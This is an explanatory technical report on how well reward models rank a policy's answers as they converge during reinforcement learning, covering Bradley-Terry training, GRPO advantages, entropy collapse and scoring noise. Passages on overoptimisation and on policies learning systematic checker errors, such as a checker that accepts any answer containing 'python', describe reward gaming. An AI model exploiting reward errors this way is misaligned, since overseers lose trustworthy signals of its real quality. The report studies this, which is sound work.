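# Reward model resolution as a policy's answers converge during reinforcement learning

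## Learning from a reward model, and what its resolution means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good style. Having people grade every answer produced in training would be too slow and expensive, so a second model, the reward model, gives each answer a numerical score instead. The language model being trained is called the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any prompt. Training shifts that distribution towards answers with high scores.

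A prompt might ask for a three-day trip to Kyoto on a small budget. Early in training, eight samples from the policy might be very different plans, including one built around temples, one around food and one that ignores the budget. Their scores would vary widely, and most people would agree with the reward model about which plans are bad. Much later in training, the eight plans might have the same hotel, the same temples in nearly the same order and much of the same wording, and all score between 0.8 and 0.9, where the maximum is 1. This example is invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same range to illustrate what happens to scores when a policy improves at open-ended tasks such as travel planning.

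The next update still makes the plan that scored 0.9 more likely and the plan that scored 0.8 less likely, so it matters whether the first plan is really better. It may be, but the gap could also come from a quirk of the reward model or from chance, and possibly none of the eight plans is better than the others. Can a reward model still distinguish better answers from worse ones once the policy's answers have converged, and how do its scores affect training if it can't?

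### The training loop

The loop begins when a language model already trained to follow instructions writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. People find this easier than scoring answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that a rater who could not say whether an answer merits 7.3 or 8.1 can often choose between two answers with confidence.

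To turn choices into scores, most trained reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

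A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it so that the annotators' actual choices become as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, that means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

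These formulas use only the difference between two scores, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 0.85 from such a model means nothing on its own. If raters split evenly over a pair, the average loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. In theory, a Bradley-Terry reward model should therefore learn to give the same score to answers that people like equally well.

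Some reward models are used without this training. A developer can prompt an ordinary language model to grade each answer against written criteria, like the judge in Zhang and colleagues' example. The judge's instructions set its scale, so the percentages above do not apply to it.

With a reward model in place, reinforcement learning repeats one cycle many times over. The policy samples a group of answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores each of them. The training algorithm then computes every answer's advantage: its score minus a baseline, which is roughly the score to expect from the current policy on that prompt. Finally the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

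$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$. The gradient term points towards parameters that make $y$ more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy that way and a negative one moves it the other way. Among the eight late Kyoto plans, if their mean is 0.85, the best-scoring plan has an advantage of +0.05 and the worst-scoring one −0.05. The 0.85 that they have in common drops out. Once the answers have converged, everything the reward model can teach on that prompt lies in those small differences.

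Most of this literature uses one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come, and uses that prediction as its baseline. It also clips the ratio between the policy's new and old probabilities, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, keeps the clipping but drops the value function and uses the group's mean score as the baseline. An answer's advantage therefore depends only on how its score compares with those of the other answers in its group. The usual version also divides the difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation.

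Developers often add a cost for straying too far from where the policy began. The full objective, in the form that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse, is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

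Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy puts probability on answers that are very unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Lambert notes that many codebases for training reasoning models now switch the penalty off, which amounts to $\beta = 0$.

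The usual reason for the penalty is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in a simulation, because human labels would have cost too much. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, replaced the human labellers. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on those labels, and policies were then trained on the smaller models' scores. As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the score the policy was trained on kept rising.

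### Resolution, accuracy, spread and calibration

Overoptimisation describes the course of a whole run. The late Kyoto plans raise the narrower question of how well a reward model compares individual answers from the current policy. The literature has no settled word for this, so this report uses *resolution* as a working term. A reward model's resolution is the smallest true difference in quality that it reliably ranks correctly among the current policy's answers, so a smaller figure is better. "Reliably" needs a threshold, say nine pairs in ten. "True difference" needs a measure, which can be the gold reward in a simulation or the share of careful raters who prefer one answer to the other.

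Three more familiar quantities are easy to confuse with it. An invented example with four plans keeps them apart.

| Plan | True quality (out of 100) | Score | Score × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.89 | 8.9 |
| B | 80 | 0.84 | 8.4 |
| C | 78 | 0.86 | 8.6 |
| D | 60 | 0.81 | 8.1 |

The reward model correctly orders five of the six pairs formed by the four plans but reverses B and C, so its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, is 83%. The true difference between B and C is 2 points, and the model correctly orders every pair that differs by 10 points or more. This suggests that its resolution is between 2 and 10 points, although six pairs are very little evidence.

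Multiplying every score by ten raises the score spread, meaning the standard deviation of the scores, from about 0.03 to about 0.3. The reward variance, which is the square of the spread, grows a hundredfold, since multiplying rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$, as Razin and colleagues state. The order of the plans doesn't change, so accuracy is still 83%, and B and C are still the wrong way round. Spread alone therefore doesn't indicate resolution, because the ranking can be perfect or scrambled whether the band of scores is narrow or wide. Scores bunched between 0.8 and 0.9 don't prove that the reward model has stopped ranking well, although a narrow band leaves less room for error if the scores are also noisy.

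Unlike resolution, accuracy depends on which pairs go into the average. If a reward model's resolution stays at 5 points throughout training, it will rank nearly every pair correctly early on, when the plans differ by 10 to 30 points. Later, when they differ by only a point or two, its accuracy will fall towards 50%, even though its resolution hasn't changed. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark has a related problem. During training, a reward model scores only the current policy's answers, and Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when those answers look different from the benchmark's.

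Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of imperfect rewards, accuracy treats all wrong orderings as equally harmful, although the harm also depends on the policy and the learning algorithm. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Discretizing Reward Models* that accuracy mixes two separate skills: correctly ordering answers that differ in quality (discriminative ability) and giving equally good answers equal scores (specificity).

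A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often raters prefer each answer. Across a large set of pairs where it gives the first answer a 70% chance, raters prefer the first answer in 70% of them. The multiplication by ten doesn't affect accuracy, but it does change these probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the original scores give plan A a 52% chance of beating plan D, and the multiplied scores give it 69%. At most one of those figures can be right. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) checked the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four answers. They left out the benchmark's ties category, which doesn't fit that format. Calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with benchmark accuracy, and the correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.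 A well-calibrated model can still have coarse resolution. If it gives one answer a 51% chance in every close pair and is right 51% of the time, its probabilities are accurate, but it has almost no ability to rank the answers in those pairs.

### Fixed errors and scoring noise

Suppose the reward model wrongly scores plan C above plan B. Whether it would repeat the mistake makes a large difference to training, and scoring the same two plans again is a way to check. A *fixed error* is a mistake the reward model repeats whenever it scores the same answer. *Scoring noise* is variation between scorings of the same answer. A trained reward model that computes its score the same way each time has essentially no scoring noise, so its errors are fixed. A prompted judge that samples its output word by word has both fixed errors and scoring noise.

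To measure the noise for one example query, Zhang and colleagues had the judge score each answer in a group repeatedly. The scores of a single answer varied about as much from round to round as the scores of different answers varied within a round, so one round of scoring is weak evidence of which answer is best. They are less careful about the source of the noise. They model each score as true utility plus noise, and they count as noise both the randomness of the judge's sampling and its preference for certain lengths. Averaging over a hundred rounds would shrink the sampling noise to a tenth, but it wouldn't reduce a preference for long answers, because that preference affects every round in the same way.

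Lambert mentions the common remedy of running the judge at a sampling temperature of 0, so that it always picks its most probable next word. This reduces the variance of the ratings but does not make them correct, and any remaining error is the same each time the judge rates the same answer.

Fixed errors are the more dangerous kind because a policy can learn them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers (programs or models that mark answers right or wrong), similarly distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors don't depend on anything in the answer, while systematic errors depend on some property of it, such as a format or a keyword, that a policy can learn to produce.

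Systematic errors in a reward can do much more harm than random ones. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and success on their arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. When this kind of false acceptance happened only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because the trigger no longer earned enough reward. Random errors can also make training fail, as when another model in Lv and colleagues' study collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of questions. These experiments all used right-or-wrong checkers. A reward model with a continuous score can make much smaller errors, but systematic errors should still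 do more harm than random ones.

Gao and colleagues' simulation supports that. They worked out that if the trained score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would partly select for lucky errors, but the gold score would still rise whenever the trained score did. In the simulation, the gold score fell while the trained score rose, so either the noise was less well behaved or something other than noise was at work, and errors that a policy can seek out are an obvious candidate.

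Even a small fixed error can matter. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a policy can learn a reward model's small, arbitrary preferences among equally good answers, and that it will optimize for them if they are easier to learn than real quality.

### Three explanations for the same scores

If someone checked the reward model's ordering of the eight late plans between 0.8 and 0.9 and found it little better than chance, three different things could have gone wrong. The literature often fails to distinguish them.

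The plans may be too *similar*. They still differ in quality, perhaps because one includes a museum that is closed on the day of the visit, but the texts overlap so much that the reward model gives them nearly the same score, and its errors are larger than the remaining difference. This is a failure of resolution. Careful raters would still agree on which plan is better, and a judge that compared the plans side by side might catch differences that separate scores miss.

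Alternatively, the plans may have moved too far from the reward model's training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes overoptimisation to this kind of shift. The reward model learned from pairs of answers that the starting policy wrote. Its parameters are the best fit to human preferences on answers of that kind, and in general other parameters would fit the policy's current answers better. If no setting of the parameters captures human preferences exactly, this remains true even with unlimited labels on the old answers. On this account, the similarity of the plans doesn't matter, and the reward model would do just as badly on eight very different plans equally far from its training data.

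The plans may also be equally good, in which case no correct order exists and the ideal reward model would return eight identical scores. Viswanathan and colleagues give the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. Any gap between the scores of two correct answers is an error, and finer resolution would not help. Careful raters would split evenly or call it a tie.

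Ordinary training tends to produce all three together, which makes them hard to separate. *ArenaRL* attributes the bunched scores in one place to answers growing similar and in another to answers converging on a narrow band of high quality. But these changes can occur separately. Two solutions to an algebra problem may differ only by a minus sign that makes one of them wrong. If theதask is to name a Wimbledon champion, two answers can have no words in common and be equally correct. A policy may settle on near-duplicates of an answer that was common in the reward model's training data, or on a phrasing that never appeared there. A fall in ranking accuracy during training is consistent with all three. To distinguish them, an experiment has to compare similar with dissimilar answers at the same distance from the training data, and it needs independent evidence that one answer in each pair is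 better.

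## How reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike

Answers converge because each update moves probability from answers that score below the policy's current average to answers that score above it. As low-scoring answers become rare, the average rises, and an answer that used to score above it may now score below it. The policy ends up producing fewer distinct answers, with scores that are higher and closer together.

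### The idealised update

The mathematics is simplest if training can change each answer's probability independently and follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, not by how much the parameters change. Without a KL penalty, the probability of answer $y$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi_t(y)}{dt} = \pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r_t\big)$$

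where $\bar r_t$ is the policy's mean reward at time $t$. An answer's proportional growth rate is therefore its reward minus the average. Biologists and game theorists know this as the replicator equation, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, derive the same rate and then work out what happens to the mean reward:

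$$\frac{d\bar r_t}{dt} = \sum_y r(y)\,\pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r_t\big) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(r)$$

The mean rises at a rate equal to the reward variance, so a policy whose answers all score about the same improves very slowly.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and the policy starts with equal probability on each. Solving the equation shows that the policy changes over time as follows. The time unit is arbitrary because it depends on the learning rate.

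| Time | A (1.0) | B (0.9) | C (0.2) | Mean reward | Score spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 52% | 41% | 7% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 62% | 37% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

B gains probability at first, because its reward of 0.9 is well above the starting average of 0.7, and begins to lose it once the average passes 0.9. C drops below 1% shortly after time 5, but B doesn't until about time 46. So for most of the run, the only thing left to learn is whether A is better than B.

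The gap of 0.1 between A and B settles that question in the end, however small it is. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities grows at a constant rate equal to the gap, so a gap of 0.01 would have the same effect in ten times as long. If B is really the better answer and the reward model has the two the wrong way round, training removes C correctly and then spends the rest of the run removing the best answer. (A KL penalty would halt the process before B vanished.)

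If A and B instead both scored 1.0, the natural gradient would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* notes that the ordinary gradient does not preserve this ratio. Under the ordinary gradient, an answer's growth also depends on its current probability, so the more probable of two answers with the same score pulls further ahead as long as worse answers remain.

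Spread can rise before it falls. If the policy starts with an excellent but very rare answer, the variance grows as that answer becomes common and shrinks only once it dominates. Real training also departs from the equation. Developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it is slow to compute. A language model's answers also share parameters, so an update that makes one Kyoto plan more likely does the same for plans with similar text.

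### Wording, meaning, quality and score

The three-answer example specifies only the scores, so A and B could differ by one word or have nothing in common. "Convergence" can refer to wording, meaning, true quality or score, and answers can converge in any one of these without converging in the others.

The two algebra solutions that differ only by a minus sign have converged in wording but not in meaning or quality. The answers that name different Wimbledon champions are equally correct, but if the reward model scores one of them higher, they have converged only in quality. Answers can also converge in meaning. Suppose the policy settles on a single Kyoto itinerary and presents it sometimes as a clear timetable and sometimes as a rambling paragraph in which the prices are hard to find. The plan is the same each time, but the wording, the usefulness and probably the score differ.

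Scores can converge even when the answers do not. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to check claims against source documents and explain its verdicts. Its first reward was 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so an answer with sound reasoning but a wrong verdict scored 0, the same as output the scoring program could not parse. Under a replacement reward that also graded the reasoning, the soundly reasoned answer scored about 0.63 and the unparseable output still scored 0.

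A policy's reasoning can also become alike across prompts, which can't be seen within a single group. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that a policy trained to act over several turns can vary its reasoning within each prompt while using the same stock templates for every prompt. Entropy, the usual measure of diversity during training, stays high when this happens. It can also fall harmlessly, because the policy has become more specialised and confident. Wang and colleagues' measure of how much the reasoning depended on the prompt had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

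### Entropy collapse

Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is zero when the policy always picks the same next token. Entropy mostly tracks wording, since a policy that alternates at random between synonyms has some entropy but no variety of ideas. It is still a useful guide to how varied a policy's answers are. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between a model's entropy during training and the diversity of its sampled answers.

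The broadest measurements come from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, with no KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

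Cui and colleagues also explain the fall. For the idealised update with learning rate $\eta$, the change in entropy after one step is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(y),\,A(y)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the answers that are already likely under the policy also have high advantages. In the three-answer example, the covariance between likelihood and advantage is zero at the start, because all the answers are equally likely. It becomes positive as soon as A becomes more likely than the others. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which rewarding a good answer that the policy rarely gives flattens the distribution and raises entropy. The first case is more common when the model starts out reasonably competent. When Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance in a 7-billion-parameter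 model, it stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. It was also very unevenly distributed across tokens. At the first step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

Some of the likely answers that training reinforces are bad. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO training, their model gave higher probability to both its correct and incorrect answers, and that the gap between the two had narrowed.

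### When diversity holds up

Small details of the algorithm can determine whether entropy collapses. One is how far a token's probability can change before PPO and GRPO clip the update. With the common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to about 60% before its updates stop, but a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. The limit therefore slows the rise of rare tokens that turn out to be good. Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%, and entropy rose during training instead of falling. When they loosened only the lower limit, which lets the policy suppress unlikely tokens faster, the collapse became worse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports, from experiments on mathematics, that suitable clipping can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or KL penalty.

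Reusing each batch for several updates strengthens the effect of clipping on entropy. In Jin and colleagues' runs, extra updates made entropy fall faster under the ordinary clipping limits and rise faster under the higher one. Less varied training problems also tended to lower entropy. The number format also affects entropy. Many training programs round the policy's log-probabilities to 16 bits, and Petrenko and colleagues prove that with the common bfloat16 format this rounding biases the measured probability ratios upwards. Good tokens then reach the upper limit too early while bad ones have more room to fall, which pushes entropy down.

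An entropy bonus, an extra reward for staying uncertain, is the most direct remedy, but it is hard to tune. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.001 and below had little effect, 0.01 made entropy grow out of control, and 0.005 kept it stable but didn't improve results over other baselines. Jin and colleagues applied the bonus only when entropy fell below its value at the start of training. Entropy then stayed near that value, while accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus.

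Other methods act on the few tokens that drive the collapse. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov, which ignores the updates for some of the tokens with the highest covariance, and KL-Cov, which penalises changes to the probabilities of such tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library they used, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which ordinary GRPO flattened out. The average score of a 32-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training an agent, reports that entropy fell only from about 0.73 to 0.64 over a training run with Clip-Cov.

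It is less clear whether higher entropy makes a better model. Cui and colleagues fitted a curve in which performance rises only as entropy falls, but Jin and colleagues' run with stable entropy shows that this trade-off is avoidable. Petrenko and colleagues found that test accuracy correlated more with a policy's entropy throughout training than with its final entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), however, the final ranking of methods did not match their entropy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71% of a standard mathematics test. A Clip-Cov run with a model of the same size fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

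These results come mainly from mathematics, coding and tool use, where a program can check the answer. They show how the policy update narrows the distribution of answers, but a learned reward model also rewards some styles more than others, which might narrow the wording in ways that a correctness check would not.

### Diversity in open-ended answers

In the standard before-and-after comparison for open-ended tasks, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with RLHF gave less diverse answers than models only fine-tuned on examples. Most of the newer evidence concerns finished models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers meant to represent each answer's meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's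 answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts.

Jiang and colleagues did not use especially cautious sampling settings. They set the temperature to 1.0, which samples from the model's own probabilities without sharpening them, though they did cut off the least likely tokens. In a second experiment, they raised the temperature to 2.0 and used a sampling method intended to increase diversity. This produced fewer near-copies, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

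Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated prompts are the wrong comparison, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs expressing different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

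Schaeffer and colleagues' check on the best-known example supports the same conclusion. Asked for a metaphor about time, 15 models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. The answers were heavily concentrated, but they still included a long tail of rarer images, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity.

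Neither study compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so neither shows how much it contributed. The objection about embeddings also affects how to interpret reward model errors, because two answers with a similarity of 0.8 are not necessarily near-duplicates. If a reward model misorders such a pair, their similarity may not be the cause.

### Tied scores under pass/fail and learned rewards

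In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured convergence in the scores. They used GRPO to train a model that operates a phone, and recorded the advantage of every sampled answer. The share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% at the start of training to 48% later in training.

These percentages count answers, and the share of groups with almost no spread could be somewhat different, because an answer that scores close to its group's mean also has an advantage near zero. Tied groups probably still caused most of the rise, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the typical advantage large unless the scores are almost identical. Hu and colleagues also explain the rise this way, saying that the policy became more predictable, so groups in which every answer failed or every answer succeeded became common.

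Their rewards came from rules, such as whether the action matched a reference action. With pass/fail rewards, ties become common simply because the policy improves. If it solves a problem half the time, the chance that all eight samples succeed is 0.4%. At a success rate of 95% the chance is 66%, and at 99% it is 92%. The rewards tie even if the eight solutions use eight different methods. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the reward gives the policy no training signal. Cui and colleagues left these prompts out of training, along with those where every answer failed.

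Yuan and colleagues saw a similar loss of spread with their right-or-wrong reward, and report a standard deviation of about 0.05 by step 350. They attribute this to five to seven of the eight answers in a typical group scoring zero. That can't fully explain the figure, because even one success among eight gives a standard deviation of 0.33. An average of 0.05 would require all eight answers to get the same score in most groups.

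A learned reward model, by contrast, gives continuous scores, so eight good answers will rarely get exactly the same one. They might score between 0.84 and 0.86, and one of them will almost always score highest, even if it is no better than the rest. Hu and colleagues' 48% mostly counts groups in which every answer got the same reward. A learned reward model would still have ranked those answers, so the figure does not estimate how often near-ties occur under such a model.

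## When similar answers are harder to rank

The highest-scoring answer in a group is more likely to be the best when the reward model's errors are small compared with the true differences in quality. As a policy's answers converge, those differences usually shrink, but the errors may shrink too. If both shrink in proportion, the reward model ranks the late answers as accurately as the early ones.

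### Quality spread and error spread

Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, measured on the same scale. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and normally distributed across the policy's answers to a prompt, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ (the quality spread) and $\sigma_e$ (the error spread). For two answers drawn at random, the chance that the reward model orders them correctly is then

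$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_e}\right)$$

The reward model's accuracy in ranking two answers depends only on the ratio between the spread of its errors and the spread of the answers' quality. Accuracy is 75% when the two spreads are equal, approaches 100% as the errors become negligible, and approaches 50% as the errors become much larger than the differences in quality. This follows from a relation between correlation and rank order that dates from 1909. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives the relation for normally distributed data.

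A trained reward model makes the same error each time it scores a given answer. Its errors can still be treated as random because, as Viswanathan and colleagues point out, the policy samples its answers at random, so the error varies from one sampled answer to the next.

| | Quality spread | Error spread | Accuracy | Smallest gap ordered correctly nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answers | 1 | 0.5 | 85% | 0.91 |
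| Late answers, same errors | 0.25 | 0.5 | 65% | 0.91 |
| Late answers, errors shrink in proportion | 0.25 | 0.125 | 85% | 0.23 |

The last column is the reward model's resolution, which under these assumptions is about 1.8 times the error spread. In the second row, accuracy falls by 20 points but resolution stays the same. About half of the early pairs differ by more than 0.91, compared with 1% of the late pairs. In the third row, resolution becomes four times finer, which is just enough to offset the convergence.

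For a single pair, no assumption about distributions is needed. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the order stays correct whenever the error in the score gap is smaller than the true gap. Viswanathan and colleagues prove a similar result for quality that comes in whole levels. If every answer's error is less than half the score difference between neighbouring levels, the reward model correctly orders every pair of answers at different levels.

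### Errors that two answers share

A ranking depends on the difference between two scores, so an error that raises both equally doesn't affect it. If the errors in two answers' scores have a correlation of $c$, the error spread in the accuracy formula becomes $\sigma_e\sqrt{1-c}$. In the second row of the table, a correlation of 0.94 would bring accuracy back up to 85% without making either score more accurate.

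A reward model error that depends only on the prompt does not change any comparison between answers to that prompt, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note in *Poolwise* (2026).

These prompt-level effects can also make a reward model look better at ranking than it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a language model judge's scores with reference scores for answers to 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, and reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same prompt doesn't use those differences.

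Besides a prompt-level error, near-duplicates may share errors caused by features they have in common. If a reward model overrates a confident tone and all eight Kyoto plans have that tone, each gets the same undeserved bonus. The bonus would distort a comparison with a plan without that tone, but not a comparison among the eight.

### When errors shrink with the differences

The simplest model in which errors shrink is a reward that is linear in features of the answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, write such a reward as $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and answer, and $w$ gives each number a weight. The score gap between two answers is then the weights times the difference in features, $\delta = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. If true quality is also linear in these features,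 with weights $w^*$, then

$$\text{true gap} = w^{*\top}\delta, \qquad \text{error in the gap} = (w - w^*)^\top\delta$$

Halving $\delta$ halves both, so whether the reward model ranks the answers correctly depends on the direction of the difference (which features differ and in what proportions), not its size.

In an invented example, each Kyoto plan is scored on how well it fits the budget and how long it is. The true weights are 2 for budget fit and −0.2 for length, because readers slightly prefer shorter plans. The reward model has learned weights of 1.8 and 0.3.

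| How the first plan differs from the second | True gap | Score gap | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget fit higher by 1 | 2 | 1.8 | right |
| Budget fit higher by 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.018 | right |
| Length greater by 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | wrong |
| Length greater by 0.01 | −0.002 | 0.003 | wrong |

The reward model ranks plans correctly when they differ only in budget fit, even if the difference is slight. When plans differ only in length, it ranks them incorrectly, no matter how large the difference is. Convergence would therefore reduce accuracy in this case if it removed the differences in budget fit but left the differences in length.

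The comparisons in the training data determine which directions a reward model learns well. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) derives a bound on the uncertainty about a pair that is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$$

where $\Sigma$ summarises the feature differences in past comparisons. The bound shrinks in proportion to $\delta$, but it is large if past pairs rarely differed in that direction. If annotators almost never saw two plans that differed mainly in length, the weight on length could be badly wrong.

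Real reward models have a linear last layer, but the earlier layers that compute its features are not linear. A smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough distance, so the same reasoning can still apply to small differences. The reasoning fails if a small change to the text causes a large jump in the features, or if the features omit something that affects quality. For example, a reward model with no information about opening hours can't mark a plan down for visiting a museum on a day it is closed, however similar the plans are otherwise.

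### Errors that stay the same size

Scoring noise doesn't generally shrink as answers become more alike, since it is present even when a judge scores the same answer twice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Variation between repeated scorings made up 44.7% of the variance in the scores, and differences between questions made up the rest. Some of those differences would cancel when comparing answers to a single prompt, so noise could make up a larger share of the variance there.

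*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested a case closer to a converged group. A judge scored eight successive versions of the output for each of 39 tables, scoring each version three times. All three scores were identical for 69% of the outputs, but the rankings were much less stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the three rankings of a table's outputs averaged 0.36, although tied scores may have lowered that figure. The same output or outputs ranked first all three times for only 41% of the tables.

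Averaging repeated scores reduces noise only with the square root of the number of scorings, so if the answers converge until their spread in quality is a quarter of what it was, keeping the same accuracy takes 16 times as many scorings. Lowering the judge's sampling temperature can reduce the noise without extra scorings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that sampling temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge.

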